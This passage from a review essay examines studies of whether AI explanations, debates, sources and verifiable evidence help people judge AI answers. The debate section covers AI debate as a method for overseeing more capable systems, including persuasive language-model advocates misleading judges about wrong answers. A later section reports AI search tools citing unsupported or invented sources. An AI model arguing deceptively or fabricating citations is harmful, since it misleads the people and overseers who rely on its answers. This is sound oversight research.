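| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They reason that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. But people with trace summaries also did both, by 5.6 and 3.2 percentage points. People with full traces accepted 14.6 points more right answers than the answer-only group and almost exactly as many wrong ones, which gave them the highest d′ in the study. They also tied with the two-sided group for the highest accuracy, 60.4%.

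The paper's description of reasoning traces as persuasive but uninformative does not fit these figures either. If traces had only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too. One-sided explanations fit that description better, though not fully, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points but of right answers by 13.6.

None of these rankings is reliable. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so a difference in d′ has to be at least roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant. The largest difference in the table is 0.42. The threshold is probably higher than 0.5, because each person contributed several judgments. The results are compatible with all four kinds of explanation being equally helpful, and with none helping at all. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these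 comparisons in their main text.

What they call false trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong. This is different from the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which they call misjudgment. With an AI that is right with probability *a*,

false trust = (1 − *a*)*F* / [*aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*],

where *H* and *F* are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Since the AI in the study was right half the time, this reduces to *F* / (*H* + *F*). The rate was highest for people who saw the answer alone (47.3%), which Palod and colleagues put down to their limited knowledge of the subjects. These people accepted right and wrong answers almost equally often, so nearly half of what they accepted was wrong.

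One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% but lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%, because acceptance of right answers rose more. The paper states that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces significantly increased false trust over the answer alone, but by its own definition every kind of explanation reduced it. False trust also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be about 9% for the answer alone and 7% with two-sided explanations.

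A more accurate AI would also change which explanation looks best. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates again stayed the same, people would be right about 72% of the time with full traces, 71% with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones. All three figures are well below the 90% people would get by accepting every answer.

Full traces may have helped because a confused trace warned people that the answer could be wrong. People rated full traces the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found 56.5% of them helpful, compared with 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the AI right 87% of the time and were correct in 56% of those judgments. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the AI right only 36% of the time and were correct in 67%.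 According to Palod and colleagues, most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces or summaries were wrong. A tidy summary could remove the warning, which would fit the lower d′ for summaries (0.39, compared with 0.57 for full traces), though that gap may be chance.

Palod and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with each problem. When people thought they might solve it given more time, they were most accurate with two-sided explanations (64%, compared with 47% for the answer alone). When they could not solve it, they were slightly more accurate with full traces than with two-sided explanations (59% against 57%). When they said they knew the answer, they were most accurate with the AI's answer alone (80%) and were right only 62% of the time with two-sided explanations. Arguments against a right answer might confuse someone who already knows it. But the 62% figure appears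 to rest on only one or two dozen judgments, so it is weak evidence of harm.

### Anticipating a person's mistake

For the exercise task, Buçinca and colleagues designed each contrastive explanation to compare the AI's suggestion with the choice a person was likely to make. To predict that choice, they collected unaided choices from online workers and trained a simple model on them. A second model, based on an expert's rankings, scored how well each exercise suited a character's fitness, goals and preferences. Software then listed the points on which the AI's suggestion and the predicted human choice differed, and GPT-4 turned the list into sentences.

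The 628 participants chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with help (except one group, which had none), and then for another five without help. They had seven exercises to choose from. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14 characters (71.4%). The main outcome was the score on the last five characters, adjusted for the score on the first five.

| Help with the 14 characters | Right answers afterwards, without help | Wrong suggestions followed |
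|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from explanations that contrasted the answer with a likely human choice than from one-sided explanations. The gain of eight percentage points was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question per person on a five-question test. The gain over explanations that used a random alternative was only marginally significant, so there is weaker evidence that the alternative has to be a likely mistake. Nobody tested whether the learning lasted.

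Contrasting the AI's suggestion with a likely choice did not reduce overreliance. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions whether they saw these contrasts or one-sided explanations. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 58% with one-sided explanations and 56% with contrasts. Across everyone with AI help, people chose correctly on an average of 14% of the characters where the AI was wrong. If both groups matched that average, they accepted about 76% of the right suggestions with one-sided explanations and 73% with contrasts. There is therefore no sign that contrasts helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones while they were using the AI.

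But the experiment gave contrasts little chance to reveal the AI's errors. To make the AI err, the researchers had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the alternative was the next most likely wrong one. A participant who rejected the AI's argument and switched to the alternative was therefore still wrong. Comparing two wrong options did not help people much, but as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge, contrasts might reduce overreliance if the alternative were better than the AI's suggestion.

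In the experiment with meals, cognitive forcing (such as having people answer first) reduced overreliance, at least on which ingredient to remove. But in this experiment, people who chose first still followed 59% of the wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining why the AI's choice was better than the person's own was especially persuasive. A contrastive explanation can be directed against the reader's view even when that view is right.

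Better skills could still reduce overreliance later, since someone who knows more about exercise is more likely to notice a bad suggestion. The final test did not include AI advice, so the study did not measure this.

### Debates with a human judge

A two-sided explanation usually presents each argument once, while in a debate the two sides can also answer each other. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems defend different answers, and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the more truthful side has an advantage that grows as it attacks its opponent's claims.

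Debate experiments are easier to interpret in one respect, because the judge picks one of two answers without getting a recommendation. A general readiness to accept AI recommendations therefore cannot affect her accuracy.

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Each argument came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one they had defended, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, quotations and arguments.

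Parrish and colleagues broke down accuracy by how they had picked the wrong answer. In all three sets of questions, quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The researchers concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. Judges were about 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. In a later survey, about a quarter of the judges said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

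The failure may have occurred because neither side responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a written counterargument, with its own quotations, to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counterarguments and 72.2% after them. Some of the remaining answers were abstentions, and none of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

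This result casts some doubt on the idea that people need only compare the two sides. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments, those for right answers were better on average. In the model above, *δ* was greater than zero, at least for careful readers, yet the judges did not benefit. They may not have noticed the difference, or they may already have learned as much from the quotations as they could from the arguments.

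Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a much better result with the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges could not read the story at all, so they had to rely on what the debaters wrote and on short quotations, which the software marked as exact. After simultaneous opening statements, the judge could comment or ask questions, and then each debater replied in turn. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and could continue by giving up a few points. Most participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

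Judges were right 84% of the time after debates. Judges in the comparison group, who questioned a single advocate, were right 74% of the time. The advocate defended the right answer half of the time and could write and quote twice as much per turn. Debates were about a third shorter than the sessions with one advocate.

Comparing the experiments makes it possible to narrow down what made the difference.

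| | Exchange | Comparison | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | One argument each | Quotations without arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Argument and counterargument | Quotations without arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Repeated replies, judge's questions | One advocate | 84% against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Repeated replies, judge's questions | One advocate | No difference |

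The successful debates added repeated replies, a judge who could ask about whatever was still unclear, and practised debaters. Exact quotations cannot explain the success by themselves, because both unsuccessful experiments had them, and neither can a single round of rebuttal. The repeated replies seem to have mattered, because in a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or straight after changing their mind, so nobody had a chance to refute the judge's final reasoning.

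The two studies also made different comparisons, which may matter as much as the change in format. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a second advocate adds anything to the first. Their answers could both be right, because a second advocate may be valuable mainly for quoting passages that the first left out. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw only the quotations, so their experiment cannot test this.

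Debate also needed capable debaters. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges did no better after debates than after hearing a single advocate. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to make a difference. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a stronger debater might have found. In 52% of the errors with a single human advocate, the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence, which a stronger advocate might do even better. If Michael and colleagues are right, greater skill should make debates more informative and one-sided arguments more misleading.

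*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested that prediction by making language models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge was likely to prefer. When the judges were also language models, they became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advocates did, because the advocates improved more when defending wrong answers. Debate also helped human judges. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

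More recent experiments use questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed controversial factual claims correctly about 70% of the time after a debate, and less often after hearing from a single advocate.

The newest study is less conclusive than its title suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Unlike in the story experiments, the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

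Each participant chose between two statements before and after reading. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, a statistically significant increase, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advocate. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if reading a debate had only led people to guess again. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which is too few for the difference between the two final scores to be statistically significant.

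Two further groups, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models, strengthen the case somewhat. Adding them to the main group gives about 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion, a real but modest improvement over guessing. Discussion afterwards added almost nothing. After debates, judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments in that analysis.

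According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies that did not use a hidden text found that debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Their own result suggests that debate can help people on unfamiliar subjects, even without quotations verified by software. A judge who has neither knowledge of the subject nor verified quotations must decide which of two confident factual claims to believe, the same difficulty readers had with Joe Torre's rank.

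When one side of a debate is the AI's actual recommendation, the judge's accuracy should also be compared with the AI's own accuracy rather than with chance. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a judge who guessed would have been right half the time, so 84% is impressive. But a person advised by an AI that is right 90% of the time could do better by accepting every answer.

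## Explanations that give readers evidence to check

Someone who has read two confident arguments about Joe Torre's rank among baseball managers could settle the matter with a list of managers and their wins. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that explanations lead to complementary performance in AI-advised decisions only to the extent that they similarly let a person verify the answer. In their view, whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters for this purpose.

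### Checking compared with solving

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI's answer that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the AI draws the route, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Some hard problems in computer science are also easier to check than to solve. A computer may need an exponentially long search to find out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but it can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

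Suppose an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which is the task she wanted help with. Highlights can settle other kinds of question, such as where Albert Einstein was born. One highlighted sentence is enough if it comes from a trusted encyclopedia and states that he was born in Ulm.

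If checking were free and always conclusive, a person would accept the AI's right answers and solve the remaining problems herself. With an AI of accuracy *a* and a person who is right alone with probability *h*, their joint accuracy would be

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

Fok and Weld apply this to an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. An AI and a person who are each right 80% of the time would reach 96% together. The formula assumes that the person is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is optimistic if some cases are hard for both.

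Many checks are less conclusive. A line that crosses a wall shows that this route fails, but another route may exist. A valid route to one exit is also little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would be enough, although the reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

To support their argument, they classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and people did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanations allowed verification and people achieved complementary performance. In the other three, people achieved complementary performance with explanations that did not allow verification, but they also achieved it without any explanations.

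This perfect pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count interactive written reasons for multiple-choice questions as allowing verification, but not the arguments in Parrish and colleagues' study, which writers supported with quotations from the story.

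### Explanations that help without settling the answer

An explanation can expose a mistake without letting anyone verify the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld accept that noticing such flaws has led to complementary performance in a few studies, but they think this is rare. An AI can make a mistake for a plausible reason or be right for a bad one. A doctor who correctly distrusts the AI still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

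Explanations can also help by showing people which answers to look up elsewhere. The reviewer, for example, checked only the claims whose explanations had noticeable flaws, though none of those explanations verified an answer. Cohen and colleagues explained every option on law-school questions, and their explanations may be another exception, though the students might have done just as well alone.

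Fok and Weld can allow for such cases because they treat verification as a matter of degree. For example, a line that covers 90% of the route through a maze may save enough effort to be useful. This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, since almost any explanation that helps people could count as partial verification.

For some decisions, no explanation could verify the answer. For example, a lender might follow an AI's prediction that a borrower will repay, and the borrower might unexpectedly default. Her decision was a mistake only in hindsight, as was accepting some of the wrong predictions in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. Fok and Weld would judge her by whether she had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. This is fairer to her, but researchers must then estimate how accurate she and the AI could each have been expected to be.

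### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests the part of the argument about effort. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier, and should do little when the task is already easy or the explanation is hard to use.

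Across five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most experiments, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

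| Comparison | Mazes | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
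| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If these estimates are in log odds, the usual scale for such models, then on hard mazes the highlighted route would lead someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers to accept only about 15%. Accuracy also rose on the hard mazes, so people were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a fall on medium mazes but did not find a clear one. Their best estimate there is still a drop from 50% to about 29% in acceptance of wrong answers, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

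The written directions listed every step ("left, up, right, up"), which made them laborious to follow. People who saw them overrelied about as much as people who saw only the answer. Perhaps the directions failed to persuade people because a list of moves gives no reason to believe that an exit is the right one.

In an exploratory experiment on hard mazes, the line tracing the suggested route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. If each of them judged three wrong answers, as the design implies, the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as about 6%. The blue line also has limited practical value, because software that can detect an illegal route could withhold the answer instead of relying on a person to notice the colour.

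The effect of the bonus supports the idea that people respond to the benefits of checking, though they did not follow a strict financial calculation. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of the mazes, a check that always leads to the right exit is worth 12.5 cents on average with the higher bonus and 0.25 cents with the lower one. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those sums would pay for about 38 seconds and less than one second of work. Yet the fiftyfold difference in the bonus had a smaller estimated effect than the highlighted line.

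The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, for fewer credits. The lower amount changed after each choice until the two options were almost equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. On medium mazes, 19 credits were worth roughly two cents.

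Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. Their predictions were mostly preregistered, which makes this stronger evidence than a classification of past studies. But the mazes were an ideal case, because the route shown was valid whenever the answer was right and visibly broken whenever it was wrong. Few real questions can be checked so clearly, and some participants found the mazes fun.

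### Sources under an answer

AI products commonly offer a list of links, which is less conclusive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT. In the first part of the study, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it nine of those times. One question was how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer, then discovered the mistake after checking sources.

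In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and got no feedback. Kim and colleagues generated the explanations with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in summer 2024. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

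| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 8.8 percentage points and of wrong answers by 6.7, averaged over answers with and without sources.

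When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. Even so, people with sources were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sources also raised people's confidence after wrong answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

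Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7. If those effects stayed the same regardless of the AI's accuracy, adding the explanation would improve decisions when the AI was right more than about 57% of the time and worsen them when it was right less often.

A source can prevent a mistake only if the reader opens it, finds and understands the relevant passage, and changes her mind. In the experiment, 61% of people never opened a source, and only 15% opened at least one every time they had the chance. People opened a source for 154 of the 616 wrong answers that came with sources, and they still accepted 63% of those 154, although the linked pages were real and generally accurate. When they had sources but did not open any, they accepted 76% of the wrong answers. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin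 with, so the difference may not be due to reading them.

### Contradictions in the explanation

Some wrong explanations contained the evidence needed to reject them. Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader could work out from these figures that the share was about half.

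Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time with contradictory explanations and 83.3% with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and with only three questions, the difference may partly reflect the topics. They also describe overreliance as lower with contradictory explanations than with no explanation, but that difference was only about 3.5 points and could easily be chance. Still, people usually accepted a wrong answer even when its own explanation contradicted it, so having evidence on the screen is not enough.

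### Documents on the same screen

People open evidence more often when it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Each participant saw one of three kinds of text with the verdicts: a restatement of the verdict, reasons for it, or reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants could open two evidence documents inside the task window, and had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

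| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Only three of the 208 people opened no documents. The documents were easier to reach than a link and may also have seemed more central to the task.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can access evidence. But each group made only about 280 judgments of wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed differences smaller than about eight points. People given reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts 4.0 points more often and right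 ones 3.3 points more often, which is compatible with a modest persuasive effect.

The experiment also cannot show that the documents reduced overreliance, since every group had them. The option of doing more research may partly explain the low rates at which people used wrong verdicts. It was an easy choice for anyone in doubt, because nobody who chose it had to do the research.

Explanations reduced how often people opened the documents. A good summary can save readers time, but it also leaves them more dependent on the evidence the AI selects. The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, so Sun's finding that people who used the evidence tended to trust the AI less comes from the same participants.

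### Explaining uncertainty

Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to work better than explanations of its verdict. To explain the uncertainty, software found pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that agreed or conflicted, and a language model then described how each pair had affected the AI's certainty. These explanations could direct readers to the part of the evidence that needs checking.

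The uncertainty explanations were sometimes hard to follow, and some participants found them contradictory and confusing. For example, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. One reason given was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, which had made the AI less certain that the claim was false. The ordinary explanation was more useful because it quoted the evidence that a well-placed windmill could repay the energy in three years or less.

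These explanations also had little chance to help, because Warren and colleagues designed the experiment so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. People used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones, but using the low-certainty verdicts less often could not improve their decisions. Uncertainty explanations might help more when a system's certainty is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

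### Evidence that does not support the claim

Even a reader who understands a source can be misled if the source is wrong or incomplete. The windmill claim came from a meme that shortened a quotation. The original passage said that a badly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, but one on a good site could do so within three years. A link to the shortened quotation would seem to support a false claim. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study did not know who had written the documents, and some judged them by whether they contained statistics, which is a poor test of reliability.

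A citation may also lead to a real and accurate page that does not support the sentence it accompanies. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that popular AI search engines often produced unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Another 2023 study found that ChatGPT had invented sources. Both studies tested outdated systems, so they do not show how often current products make these errors. Readers may catch the problem if they open such a citation, but otherwise the citation may only make the answer look more credible.

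*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface meant to show these failures to researchers who use a language model to summarise scientific papers. The interface divides both the papers and the model's answer into separate claims, matches them, and links each claim in the answer to supporting passages. It marks claims in the answer that have no support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Ordinary citations cannot reveal such omissions. Language models do part of the extraction, so the links can contain errors.

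Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail but did not edit its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that this caution did not change how much the participants relied on the model, probably because the participants had little time and the interface was cluttered.

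The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of reliance. The researchers counted the characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original text into the edited version. Someone who carefully checks a correct paragraph and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never reads it, and deleting a "not" that made a sentence false barely changes the score. The study shows that lower trust did not lead to more rewriting, but not whether people corrected more of the model's errors. Zhu and colleagues' outside fact-checks also marked unsupported claims and helped raters reject more wrong answers, but those raters were language models with no deadline.

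### Evidence without a recommendation

All of these designs start with the AI's answer and leave the person to check it. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation, an approach he called evaluative AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes how such a system might tell a doctor that diseases A and C are the most likely. The doctor then chooses which to explore, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. Miller argues that people naturally narrow a problem down to a few hypotheses and then test them, whereas a recommendation makes them start from the AI's hypothesis. He intended the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently, where the extra effort is worthwhile.

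A two-sided explanation also presents opposing considerations, but the system selects the topic. Miller's proposal lets the person decide which possibilities to investigate and when.

Kornowicz reports that Le and colleagues ran the first test in 2024, asking people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. People who saw evidence for and against each option made better decisions than people who got recommendations or explanations alone, without taking longer.

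Kornowicz's own experiment found no such benefit. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people in Germany earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. They worked alone, with an AI's estimate, with evidence for and against, with both, or with evidence they could open by pressing buttons. The last group was closest to Miller's proposal, but its estimates were not significantly better, and its members engaged only superficially with the evidence.

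Each participant's average score is noisy because it is based on only four estimates. Each estimate was scored by its squared difference from the outcome, so an estimate of 70% would score 0.09 if the person's income was above the median and 0.49 if it was not. One surprising case could therefore change a participant's average by 0.10, which is a large amount given that always answering 50% scores 0.25.

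The evidence showed how much each characteristic, such as a person's age or job, had moved the AI's estimate up or down. Checking it could not reveal what anyone earned, so Fok and Weld would expect little benefit. The evidence also partly revealed the AI's answer, since anyone who compared the two sides could roughly infer it. However, the house-price task has similar limits, and people did better there.

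Factual claims would be a better test, because documents can often settle them. Warren and colleagues came close to running such a test by accident when, in an early version of their task, they asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The participants concentrated on the documents and paid so little attention to the AI that the researchers redesigned the task to make them use it.
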